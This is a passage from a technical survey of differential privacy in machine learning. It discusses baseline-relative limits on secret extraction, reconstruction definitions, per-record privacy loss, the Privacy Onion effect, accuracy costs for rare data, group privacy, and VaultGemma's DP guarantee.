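The limit does not depend on the number of prompts. In Che and colleagues' version, the attacker can query the model as often as they like, adapt each prompt to earlier answers and then submit a list of m candidates. The baseline κ is then the combined probability of the m most likely secrets. With ten candidates for the door code, the limit at ε = 8 rises from 0.3% to 3%.

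If the secret is a surname that somebody without the model could guess one time in a thousand, the limit at ε = 2 is 0.7%. At ε = 8, e^ε × κ is about 3, which is no limit on a probability because it is above 1, so the limit comes from the other term in the formula and is 99.97%. The ε = 8 guarantee is the same for every secret, but it rules out almost nothing for one this easy to guess.

A positive δ adds to the limit, and for secrets that are hard to guess, it can matter more than ε. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit for the door code at ε = 2 rises from 7 to 17 in a million. For a much longer code, e^ε × κ is close to zero, so the limit is approximately δ.

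The baseline must include everything the attacker knows apart from what the model learnt from the protected record. Che and colleagues include the rest of the training data in that knowledge. If a second note mentions the same door code, κ is close to 1 and the guarantee for the first note does not limit extraction of the code. This is one reason repeated records need separate treatment.

### How unpredictable a secret must be

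The condition for safety can also be written in bits. The min-entropy of a secret, H∞, is −log₂ of the probability of its likeliest value. A random six-digit code has log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits. A list of m guesses succeeds without the model with probability at most m × 2^−H∞, so e^ε × κ stays below a tolerated risk τ whenever

H∞ ≥ ε × log₂e + log₂(m/τ)

Che and colleagues state this condition for pure DP and risks of up to 50%. For ε = 8, one guess and a tolerated risk of 1%, the secret needs 11.5 + 6.6 ≈ 18.2 bits. The door code has enough bits, but the surname has only 10. Each additional unit of ε requires about 1.44 more bits. If all values of the secret are equally likely, the condition is also necessary, because below the threshold some ε-DP procedure exceeds the tolerated risk. If some values are more likely than others, the condition is still sufficient but may be stricter than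 necessary.

A simulation by Che and colleagues shows how much an attacker's success can depend on how easy the secret is to guess without the release. They released noisy counts of a planted secret at ε = 1 and allowed the attacker four guesses. The attacker recovered a secret with only 2.5 bits of min-entropy 41% of the time, well within the limit of 76%. But guessing the four likeliest values without the release would have succeeded 35.5% of the time, so the release added only about five percentage points. When the secret was a random 10-bit value, the attacker succeeded 1% of the time under the same procedure.

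### Tighter bounds and more realistic attackers

In 2022, Balle and colleagues proved that an attacker's chance of reconstructing a training record is at most e^ε × κ. The attacker knows every other record and has a probability distribution over what the unknown one might be. A reconstruction succeeds if its error is below a chosen threshold, and κ is the best chance of getting that close without the model. The bound therefore applies to images, where requiring an exact match would be too strict.

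The bound also explains why even very large values of ε stopped Balle and colleagues' reconstruction attacks. Suppose the attacker knows only that an image's 784 pixel values form a vector of length at most 1. The chance κ that a blind guess lands within 0.5 of the image is at most 0.5^784, so the bound on the attacker's success, e^ε × κ, stays below 1 until ε reaches about 540. Real attackers know what handwritten digits look like, so their baseline is far higher, but a detailed image can still leave a lot to guess. At the other extreme, the attacker has narrowed the record down to two candidates. Balle and colleagues proved that a procedure that sufficiently limits exact reconstruction for every such pair must satisfy DP.

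Kulynych and colleagues tightened the limits by using the whole trade-off function, and showed that success ≤ 1 − f(κ) covers reconstruction, re-identification and the inference of single attributes. They applied this bound to the state-level data of the 2020 US census, which carries a guarantee of ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For this data, a standard calculation from ε allows an attack to improve on its baseline by more than 99 percentage points. The method of Balle and colleagues, which uses Rényi DP, a more detailed description of the noise, lowers this limit to 73 points, and the full trade-off function lowers it to 52.

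For Gaussian noise, 1 − f(κ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ). The table compares limits based on ε alone with the limit for a single release with Gaussian noise. For that release, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ ≈ 1.67.

| Chance of guessing without the model | ε = 2, δ = 0 | ε = 8, δ = 0 | Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.97% | 7.7% |
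| 1 in 10 | 74% | 99.97% | 65% |

So Gaussian noise gives some protection to the surname that seemed unprotected at ε = 8. For DP-SGD, privacy accounting software can compute the curve numerically.

The tighter calculation can also improve accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and required that no attack improve on its baseline by more than 15 percentage points. Using the full curve instead of Rényi DP let them meet that requirement with less noise, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

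A developer can make a model look safer than it is by choosing a favourable baseline. To estimate the risk that somebody infers a patient's HIV status, a hospital could assume an attacker who knows only how common HIV is in the population, or one who also knows the patient's age and background. The first assumption may give a much lower figure. For a model that anyone can download, Kulynych and colleagues suggest taking the worst case over all baselines. This is the largest value of 1 − f(κ) − κ, which is also the cap on memorisation. For Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, it is about 0.6.

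Real attackers often go after many people at once, know that some secrets are commoner than others, and settle for approximate matches. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, cover all of these cases. For one target, under replace-one DP with δ = 0, their limit is

success ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ)

This is the earlier formula for an observer's belief about membership, rearranged and with κ in place of the initial suspicion. It limits an attack on the surname to a 75% chance of success at ε = 8. If there are several targets whose secrets are independent, the number an attacker recovers is at worst distributed like the number of heads from tossing one biased coin per target, where each coin's chance of heads is the limit given by the formula. For example, if 10,000 patients have random four-digit PINs and an attacker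 guesses once per patient, the attacker recovers one PIN on average without the model, and at most about seven on average with a model trained at ε = 2.

Swanberg and colleagues also asked how small ε must be to protect different kinds of secret. They divided the attacker's improvement over the baseline by the largest possible improvement, and required the result to stay below 5% even for the most likely secret, at δ = 10⁻⁵. The largest ε that met this requirement was 17.8 for a random nine-digit number. It was 2.37 for names in the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from an energy company, because the surrounding text often makes a name easy to guess. It was 0.25 for nine-digit passwords, because many people choose 123456789. Tests that use only random numbers are therefore a poor guide to how well ordinary secrets are protected.

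These figures are upper limits, and actual attacks may extract much less. Swanberg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD on 100 planted secrets, each one of ten possible tokens. They compared their limit with the best possible attack on a simple Gaussian release and with a real attack on the model. The limit almost matched the best possible attack when the secrets were equally likely, but there was a gap for names and passwords, so a tighter limit may exist. At ε = 10, the attack on the model fell well short of both. One likely reason is that the attacker saw only the final model, while the guarantee covers an observer who sees every training step.

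*From Mean to Extreme* (2024) looks beyond the worst case by assuming an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data, and bounds the error of their reconstruction. The error grows with the noise, and more training steps make reconstruction easier, as in the worst-case analysis. But most real attackers know roughly what an X-ray or a clinical note looks like, so this bound may be too optimistic.

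### Whether differential privacy controls extraction

All of these results limit an attacker's success relative to a baseline. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that DP therefore does not control extraction. They count any output of protected text as extraction, whatever made it likely, so they care about the output's absolute probability. For example, a publisher can object to a model that recites a famous novel even if training on one particular copy made no difference. DP allows the recitation because a model trained without that copy might recite the novel too.

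Their formal argument compares the limit on extraction with the limit on membership inference. At ε = 1, a membership attacker can close at most 46% of the gap between a coin flip and perfect accuracy. If a model trained without the record would produce a text half the time, Swanberg and colleagues' formula allows a model trained with it to produce the text up to 73% of the time. For any ε, the extraction limit is higher than the membership limit whenever the baseline, the probability that a model trained without the record produces the text, exceeds one third. The extraction limit can be lower for a secret with a tiny baseline. Because these are upper limits, comparing them does not show that any particular model leaks.

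Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with different values of ε. DP reduced extraction, but lowering ε further had little effect, especially on ten-token passages. They see this as evidence of a gap between DP and extraction, but predictable text could also explain it. In their experiments without DP, some passages outside the training data were also easy to extract, and a smaller ε cannot make a model worse at predicting a standard email footer that it could predict anyway.

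As an alternative, they propose (l, b)-inextractability, which holds if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to make a model output any protected passage of l tokens. They estimate b from the rank of each correct token among the model's predictions. An attacker with full control over how the model samples its output can produce a token of rank r with probability at most 1/r. If every token in a ten-token passage ranks second, the attacker needs about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries, and if every token ranks first, one query is enough.

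This measure suits the publisher's problem better than ε does, and it can also be used to compare defences that have no privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues found that, at b = 32, instruction tuning combined with further training against verbatim output cut a Llama model's share of extractable book passages from 20% to 0.4%. But somebody has to compute the measure for each model and set of texts, and it does not distinguish between what the model learnt from a record and what it could have guessed.

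Che and colleagues reply that DP does limit the absolute chance of extraction as long as the baseline is low. Their cap implies that if a secret can be extracted from an ε-DP model with probability above τ, for τ up to 50%, then the baseline κ must be greater than e^−ε × τ. Any example of extraction from a DP model must therefore involve a secret with a high enough baseline, provided the example fits their definition of the attack. Liu and colleagues define it differently. They count the queries needed to make a model output the text in any context, while Che and colleagues fix the start of the record and count only the final guesses.

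The baseline needed for a given chance of extraction depends heavily on ε. For a 10% chance of extraction at ε = 1, the attacker must be able to guess the secret at least 3.7% of the time without the model. At ε = 8, the minimum falls to one time in 30,000, and even a random four-digit PIN is easier to guess than that. Che and colleagues are right that DP protects unpredictable secrets, and their condition gives the exact point at which that protection ends. But at the values of ε common in deep learning, many ordinary secrets are past that point. Liu and colleagues are also right that the baseline is hard to estimate for natural language, because the chance of guessing a phrase depends on its context and on what else the attacker has read. The cap is reliable protection for a patient's random access code but not for a well-known novel.

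### What counts as reconstruction

The baseline in these bounds is the success rate of the best fixed guess. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this choice can hide a real attack. Suppose each image in a dataset has a 50% chance of being the Mona Lisa and is otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. An attacker who has to recover any one image can guess the Mona Lisa without looking at the model and will almost always be right, so the baseline is close to 1. No attack can do noticeably better, so even one that recovers a citizen's photograph would not count as a success.

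Cohen and colleagues solve this by making each attacker their own baseline, an idea they call Narcissus resiliency. The attacker studies a model trained on a dataset S and outputs a reconstruction z. The test then compares z with S and with a fresh dataset T, drawn from the same distribution but never used for training:

Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[z matches T] + δ

The Mona Lisa matches both datasets, so an attacker who names it does not violate the condition. A citizen's photograph matches S but almost certainly not T, so an attacker who can reliably recover one does violate it. DP is a special case of this kind of definition.

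The comparison needs a known distribution and a known training procedure, and someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually knows neither. Cohen and colleagues propose a test based on program length for a fixed model and a fixed text. A text counts as extracted if a short program with access to the model can output it and no similarly short program can do so without the model. A thousand repetitions of "34" fail the test, since one line of code can print them. A long random password passes if a short program can get it from the model. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so in practice researchers can only check whether standard compression software shrinks the text much.

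The two tests can disagree about the famous novel. If almost every large web crawl contains it, the novel matches T as well as S, so reciting it doesn't count as reconstruction under the comparison with T. But no short program can print a whole novel without access to a copy, so under the program-length test the novel was extracted from the model. Liu and colleagues' concern about protected text is closer to the program-length test, while the privacy question about a single record is closer to the comparison with T.

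Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, add that an attack's success should be judged against what the attacker already knew. In the comparison of S with T, the attacker may know the distribution behind both datasets, which could already give away most of the answer. Their Bayesian version draws the distribution at random from a wider family. The attacker knows the family but not which member produced the data.

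In one of their examples, an attacker can infer membership but cannot reconstruct any record. Each record is a row of random bits. The procedure divides each row into pairs of neighbouring bits and publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are equal, which reveals half of the information in the data. Someone who holds a complete row can check whether it matches what was published. With 1,000 records of 100 bits each, a row from outside the dataset matches by chance about once in a trillion attempts, so membership inference is nearly perfect. But each single bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so nobody can guess noticeably more than half the bits of any row.

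Kaplan and colleagues prove something similar for the exact average of a table of bits, which has no DP guarantee. For a family of distributions that researchers often use to prove that memorisation is unavoidable, an attacker who sees only the average has a tiny probability of reconstructing any row with at most 4% of its bits wrong. The protection disappears if the attacker knows every row but one, because they can subtract the known rows from the total to get the last. A procedure can therefore satisfy a definition that assumes an ignorant attacker and still fail against a well-informed one. A hospital that publishes a model can't control which records an attacker already has. The DP bounds hold even if the attacker has every record but one, though that knowledge may raise κ for the missing record.

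## Why rare records lose more privacy than typical ones

A model trained with differential privacy has a single ε for all of its training records. This ε is a worst-case bound on privacy loss that must hold for any record in any dataset, so it is a poor guide to how much privacy a particular training record loses. The actual loss varies widely between records and is usually largest for rare ones. DP-SGD also tends to reduce accuracy most on cases that resemble few others.

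### How a record uses up its privacy budget

In DP-SGD, a record affects the model only through its clipped gradient. Removing the record from a batch changes the noisy gradient sum by that clipped gradient. For a given noise level and sampling rate, the privacy loss at each step therefore depends only on the clipped gradient's length. The standard calculation uses the maximum length, C, for every record at every step, whatever the data.

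The standard privacy analysis assumes that a record's gradient is at the clipping limit at every step. For a typical record, this soon becomes too pessimistic. Early in training on patient notes, for example, the model gets almost everything wrong, and most gradients are long. As it learns the phrases that thousands of notes share, its error on those notes falls and their gradients shrink. For a note about a drug reaction that no other patient had, hardly any other note's gradient changes the weights in a way that reduces the error. Clipping limits the effect of the note's own gradient, and the added noise obscures much of what remains. The model's error on the note therefore stays high, and the note's gradient can stay at the clipping limit step after step.

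Two notes show how much this matters. Suppose training takes 100 steps with C = 1 and σ = 6, and for simplicity every note takes part in every step. The rare note's gradient has length 1 throughout. The common note's gradient has length 1 for the first ten steps and 0.1 for the other 90. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, give the loss from one such step as

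loss = α × ‖g‖² / (2σ²)

Here g is the record's clipped gradient and α is a parameter of Rényi DP that is the same for both notes. Because the length is squared, a gradient a tenth as long adds a hundredth as much privacy loss. Losses add up over the steps, so the rare note's total is proportional to 100 and the common note's to 10 + 90 × 0.01 = 10.9. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these totals correspond to ε ≈ 8 for the rare note and ε ≈ 2.2 for the common one. With Gaussian noise, counterfactual memorisation is at most about 0.60 for the rare note and 0.22 for the common one.

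Similar notes protect a common note indirectly. As the model trains on them, it learns what the common note contains, so that note's gradient is smaller in later steps. Even a thousand similar notes in the same batch do not reduce how much removing one of them changes the gradient sum.

### A separate ε for each record

*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) defines privacy loss for a single record in a fixed dataset. For a dataset Z and a record z, a training procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-per-instance DP if the DP inequality holds in both directions for Z with and without z. Ordinary DP requires this for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the ordinary ε is the largest per-instance ε over all datasets and records. Wang points out that a procedure designed for ε = 10 could have a per-instance ε of 0.1 on a favourable dataset.

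Wang showed that in linear regression, a record's per-instance privacy loss grows with its leverage, a measure of how unusual its input values are, and with the error that a model trained on the other records makes when predicting it. A patient loses little privacy if their input values are typical and a model trained on the other patients' records predicts their outcome accurately.

Feldman and Zrnic measure a record's privacy loss as the worst case over all datasets that contain it. The usual rules for adding privacy losses across training steps require every step's loss to be known in advance. A record's individual loss isn't, because its gradient at step 50, for example, depends on the model after step 49, which depends on random noise. They proved that under Rényi DP the sum is still valid as long as it can never exceed a budget fixed beforehand.

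An individual privacy filter is a training method that keeps a running total of each record's privacy loss and drops the record from training before the total exceeds its privacy budget. Records with small gradients can stay in for longer, which makes better use of the data, and every record keeps the same formal guarantee. Rare records are likely to be dropped first because they use up their budgets fastest, so the filter limits their leakage but doesn't help the model learn from them.

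### Measured differences between records

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, left the training algorithm unchanged and calculated how much privacy each record had lost over the sequence of models that training actually produced. Calculating every gradient at every step would take too much computation, so they measured the gradient lengths about three times per pass through the data and assumed they stayed constant in between. In tests on 1,000 randomly chosen records, such estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the exact values.

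| Dataset | 10% of records are below | Median ε | Average ε | 10% of records are above | Stated worst-case ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the individual ε values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8. Ignoring δ, an observer who starts at 50% confidence that a record was in the training set could reach at most 73% confidence at ε = 1.0 and 99.96% at ε = 7.8. For a network that predicted gender from face photographs in the UTKFace collection, the values ranged from 0.1 to 4.5.

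A typical record's individual ε is further below the stated ε when the task is easier. About 3% of MNIST's images reached the worst case, compared with about 35% of CIFAR-10's. Digits are easy to classify, so most of their gradients shrink quickly. On CIFAR-10, half the images had an individual ε above 6.7, which is close to the stated 7.8.

The records on which the model performed worst lost the most privacy. On all the datasets, an image's individual ε had a correlation above 0.9 with the logarithm of its final training loss. Cats, the CIFAR-10 class with the lowest test accuracy, had an average ε 44% higher than cars, the class with the highest accuracy. In the gender task, the racial group with the lowest accuracy (labelled Asian in the dataset) had an average ε 35% higher than the group with the highest (labelled Indian). Yu and colleagues warn that giving a group's records more weight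 in training, a standard remedy for poor accuracy on that group, would widen the gap in privacy.

A simple membership inference attack did no better than guessing on any group when the models were trained with DP. Without DP, it was right 79.7% of the time for cats and 61.4% for ships, the class with the lowest average ε under DP. The individual ε values therefore identified a class that leaks heavily without DP, although this attack was too weak to reveal any difference between the DP models.

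The clipping threshold also affects how privacy loss is distributed across records, even if the stated ε stays the same. Yu and colleagues varied the threshold for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. About 2% of the images reached the worst-case ε when the threshold was 1.5 times the median gradient length at the start of training, compared with nearly 70% when it was a tenth of the median. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 times the median raised the average ε for cats from 4.8 to 7.4, but for ships only from 4.2 to 5.5.

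### Why many records lose less than the bound

Yu and colleagues calculated their figures by treating the observed sequence of models as fixed. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object in *Gradients Look Alike* that this gives a weaker guarantee than per-instance DP, because the sequence is random and can carry information about the record. A record might lose little privacy in the run that happened but much more in another possible run.

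The new bound accounts for all possible training runs. At each step, it uses a kind of average of the record's privacy loss over the models that training might have reached by then, with extra weight on runs where the loss is high. Estimating this average requires training several times. The standard calculation instead uses the worst possible model at each step, however unlikely training is to reach it. The new bound is looser than the standard one for the first few steps but becomes tighter later, once gradients have shrunk.

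Thudi and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST and calculated the privacy loss per step for 100 random images. The average loss fell further below the standard figure as training went on. Among 500 images from CIFAR-10, some had per-step losses orders of magnitude below the standard figure, mostly in the second half of training. Images that the network classified correctly lost less privacy on average than those it misclassified. For some images, the total ε improved more than tenfold.

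These results explain why attacks on DP models often do much worse than ε allows. For a record with a small per-instance ε, a better attack would not help, because the information is not in the model. Thudi and colleagues claim this for "many" records rather than for most, and it applies only if the attacker cannot choose the rest of the training data. An attacker who can insert records may be able to create a dataset in which the same target loses far more privacy, and only the worst-case ε covers that situation.

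More noise does not always help an individual record. Thudi and colleagues found that the tenth of MNIST images with the smallest privacy losses had disproportionately small losses when the model was trained with less noise, at ε = 10 instead of ε = 1. A likely reason is that a model trained with less noise learns common patterns sooner, so the gradients of typical images shrink faster.

### Publishing individual values

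Publishing each record's ε along with the model can leak private information, because a per-instance value depends on the private data. If a hospital announced that one patient's note had an ε of 7.8 while all the others were below 2, readers would learn that the note was unlike the rest. If that value then fell sharply after the hospital retrained the model with new patients' notes, readers could guess that a new patient had a similar condition.

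Wang therefore advises the data holder to keep per-instance values confidential, even from the people who contributed the data, since each value contains information about the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues define the value differently, so that it can be calculated from a person's record and the sequence of models alone. They consider it safe to tell each person the value for their own record, because the DP guarantee already covers the sequence of models and, by the post-processing property, the calculation reveals nothing further about anyone else. This argument does not cover showing the value to other people, because the value also depends on the person's own record.

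Summary statistics are easier to release than individual privacy losses. Yu and colleagues added enough noise to the average and several quantiles to guarantee ε = 0.1, and the results were off by only about 1%. In *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, Redberg and Wang (2021) developed a way to release the individual losses under DP, for a simpler class of models than neural networks. They note that publishing the exact values would defeat the purpose of training privately.

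Using individual ε values to change the training creates a similar problem. A hospital might calculate ε for every note, delete the notes with the highest values and train again. Which notes it deletes depends on all the notes, so the original guarantee no longer covers the result. Thudi and colleagues point out that the hospital would have to limit how much any one note can affect both the selection and the training.

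### The Privacy Onion effect

Deleting the most exposed records also works poorly in practice. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using image classifiers trained without DP. They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how often a strong membership inference attack correctly identified whether each of the 50,000 images was in the training set. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the experiment on the rest.

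Before the removal, the attack identified 1.5% of the training images when set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images outside the training set. It identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 images due to stay, so the researchers expected the same rate after retraining. The rate instead rose to 0.6%, because removing the other images had exposed some images the attack had previously missed.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for why other images became exposed after they deleted the 5,000 most exposed ones. Two independent sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of those 5,000 images, so chance was not responsible. Removing 5,000 random images left the attack's success almost unchanged, so the smaller dataset was not the cause either. The effect also remained after they removed duplicates. Finally, they tested whether networks have limited room for memorised images and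 had filled the space left by the deleted ones. They replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from another dataset to fill that space, but the remaining images were still exposed.

The best explanation is that a few similar images had been protecting each newly exposed one. Carlini and colleagues measured this with the attack's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. They looked at the ten images whose exposure rose most, excluding images with duplicates. Removing all 5,000 images raised the average advantage for these ten from 0.42 to 0.80, and removing just the 25 most influential images for each target produced more than half of that increase. In the hospital's data, two notes about the same rare reaction might partly protect each other. If the hospital deletes one patient's note at her request, the other patient's note becomes the only one of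 its kind.

An attacker could even exploit this by submitting records that resemble a target's and later asking for their deletion. For the same reason, a low individual ε or a failed attack is evidence about a record in one particular dataset, and may no longer apply after other people's records are deleted. The worst-case ε, however, holds for every dataset, including the one left after a deletion, provided the hospital trains on it with the same guarantee.

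### Memorisation scores as ε rises

DP-SGD keeps the exposed records in the data and applies the same limit to every record's influence on training. In *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the records that networks memorise most. They took the 500 CIFAR-100 images with the highest memorisation scores in Feldman and Zhang's experiments and built training sets that each contained a random half of these images and all 49,500 others. They trained 40 networks with DP-SGD at each value of ε (1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50). For each of the 500 images, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

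The average memorisation score of the 500 images rose with ε but stayed well below the theoretical limit. Ravikumar and colleagues used a limit of 1 − e^−ε, which is 0.63 at ε = 1. The tighter limit of tanh(ε/2) is 0.46 at the same ε. From ε = 10 upwards, both limits are above 0.999 and so allow almost complete memorisation. The low scores at those values show that DP-SGD suppressed memorisation far more than its ε required, even for images that networks without DP had memorised strongly.

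The experiment is less informative about any single image, because each score compares roughly 20 networks with 20 others and chance could shift it by 0.1 or more. Averaging over 500 images removes much of that error, but it can also hide a few images with high scores, and the privacy guarantee has to hold for every image.

### The cost in accuracy

Models need memorisation to classify cases with few similar training examples, so suppressing it reduces accuracy on those cases. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that DP training reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups than for others. Many researchers came to see this as an unavoidable conflict between privacy and fairness.

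Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how DP-SGD produces this effect in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. They analyse a small two-layer network whose inputs each contain a signal, which is identical for every example in a class, and a random pattern, which differs between examples but has statistical features typical of the class. The network can classify a new example by recognising the signal or, if the signal is weak, by using what it has memorised of the patterns, as it must for atypical examples.

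Clipping shrinks each update that would store a pattern, and noise disturbs what the network has already stored. The noise damages patterns more than signals. A signal lies along a single direction, so only the noise in that direction interferes with it. A pattern is spread over many of the input's d dimensions, and in the error bound for atypical examples the noise term grows roughly with √d. Without DP, more atypical examples can be easier to classify because their patterns are more distinctive, but enough noise removes that advantage from the bound.

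The theory compares upper limits on the error, and a higher limit does not prove a higher error. Zhang, Xie and colleagues therefore also ran experiments at ε = 8. On artificial data with almost no signal, networks trained without DP still classified well when the patterns were distinctive enough, while those trained with DP did badly however distinctive the patterns were. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ranked test images by how unusual they were, measured by how much each one added to the variation within its class. With DP, accuracy was clearly lower for the most unusual images than for the least unusual, whereas without DP it was nearly the same for both.

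Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, reached a different conclusion about groups of patients. They trained a network on 14 million public photographs, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on two chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a condition than to a random one without it.

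| Dataset | AUC without DP | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (224,000 X-rays) | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
| MIMIC-CXR (377,000 X-rays) | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |

Berrada and colleagues calculated how far the AUC for each patient group, defined by a combination of age, sex and race, was from that of the whole population. Over 20 training runs, these gaps were no larger on average with DP than without it. The differences between the gaps with and without DP varied more for small groups but still centred on zero. They suggest that the larger gaps in earlier research came from private models that performed poorly overall, and are not inherent to DP.

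This could explain part of the disagreement. At ε = 8 the private models' AUC was within two percentage points of the ordinary models', so there was little loss in performance to distribute unequally. Pre-training probably helps, because a network that already recognises shapes and textures has less to learn from the private data. But pre-training cannot fully explain the results, because Berrada and colleagues found similar ones for networks trained from scratch on the smaller datasets used in earlier studies.

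The choice of groups probably also matters. Zhang, Xie and colleagues selected unusual images, while Berrada and colleagues compared demographic groups, and most X-rays from a small demographic group may look much like everyone else's. If DP-SGD makes a network miss one rare condition in patients of every age, sex and race, the gaps between those groups might not change. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that their result may hold only for groups above a minimum size. Two groups can also have the same AUC but different rates of missed diagnoses when doctors apply the same cut-off score to both, because AUC measures only how well the network ranks X-rays.

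The two findings are therefore compatible. A hospital that compares only demographic groups could correctly conclude that DP has not widened the gaps between them, and still miss a loss of accuracy on rare diseases. Equal accuracy also does not imply equal privacy, and Berrada and colleagues did not measure how much privacy each patient's record lost. The face classifiers in Yu and colleagues' experiments also started from a network trained on public photographs, and the individual ε values of their training examples still differed widely.

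## Repeated records and the unit of protection

A guarantee of ε = 2 limits what a model reveals about one record, but the same text often appears in several records. A hospital may keep a discharge letter in the patient's file, in correspondence with her family doctor and in the billing system, and a web crawl can contain thousands of copies of one page. Removing one copy from the training data leaves the others, so the guarantee for one record gives little protection to the text they share, and a model can reproduce that text word for word without violating the guarantee.

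### What k copies do to the bound

To compare a model trained on k copies of a record with a model trained on none, imagine removing the copies one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so k removals change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). This rule is called group privacy. The additive allowance grows as well, because each step multiplies the allowance built up so far by e^ε and then adds another δ. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, state the rule in its simplest general form, although their own experiments use a tighter calculation for DP-SGD. Under the general rule, if a procedure is (ε, δ)-DP for one record, then for k records together it has

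ε_k = kε and δ_k = δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

If the guarantee for a single record is ε = 1, the guarantee for ten copies together is only ε = 10, with a δ about 12,800 times the original. The rule depends only on the number of records that change, so it applies equally to ten identical letters, ten paraphrases of one letter or ten unrelated notes about the same patient.

Replacing ε with kε in the earlier limits gives valid results, but they can be too pessimistic. For counterfactual memorisation, now comparing training on all k copies with training on none, the replacement gives a cap of tanh(kε/2), or 0.762 for two copies at ε = 1. Che and colleagues proved that no procedure with δ = 0 can reach this cap when there are two or more copies. The exact maximum is

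1 − e^(−kε/2) if k is even

1 − 2e^(−(k−1)ε/2)/(e^ε + 1) if k is odd

At ε = 1, two copies of a text can raise a model's chance of completing it by at most 0.632. This maximum is lower than 0.762 because the dataset with one copy must also satisfy the guarantee. An increase of 0.762 would require the chance to rise from 11.9% with no copies to 88.1% with two. But the first copy can multiply the chance of completion by at most e, which raises it from 11.9% to 32.4%. The second can divide the chance of failure by at most e, which raises the chance of completion to 75.1%. The difference between 75.1% and 11.9% is 0.632.

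A procedure that publishes the number of copies plus whole-number noise reaches the maximum exactly, and Che and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. The correction matters most when kε is small or moderate. For ten copies at ε = 0.1, the exact cap is 0.39 instead of 0.46, whereas for seven copies at ε = 2, both formulas give a cap above 0.999.

### A tighter bound for DP-SGD

The general rule has to hold for every private procedure, so it can overstate the loss for DP-SGD. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) derives the exact bound, using the fact that each copy enters a batch independently. With seven copies and a sampling rate of 1%, a batch contains no copies 93% of the time, one 6.6% of the time and two or more only 0.2% of the time, so the copies seldom combine in a single step. Ganesh treats each step as Gaussian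 noise around a random shift, whose size is the number of copies drawn times the clipping threshold, and adds up the privacy loss over all steps numerically. The result is exact for an observer who sees every step, because in the worst case the copies' gradients all point in the same direction.

The general rule can also cause numerical problems in software. To guarantee a given δ for a group, a program must first find a guarantee for one record at a much smaller δ, which may be too small for reliable arithmetic. For 2,000 steps with a sampling rate of 1%, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Ganesh found that TensorFlow Privacy returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) compared the two calculations at a fixed δ and found that the exact ε grew nearly in proportion to group size,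 while the general rule's ε grew exponentially.

### VaultGemma's guarantee

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, as the largest open model trained with DP from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained with DP-SGD on the data mixture used for Google's earlier Gemma 2, which contains 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

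The team cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence could contain part of a document or several documents. They also drew documents from better sources more often. A single document could be drawn up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. When this produced the same sequence twice, the two copies counted as separate units under the guarantee.

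The table applies the general rule to VaultGemma's guarantee. The last column gives the limit on an attacker's chance of extracting a random six-digit code with one guess. This limit comes from applying the single-copy limit once for each copy. The last two columns ignore δ.

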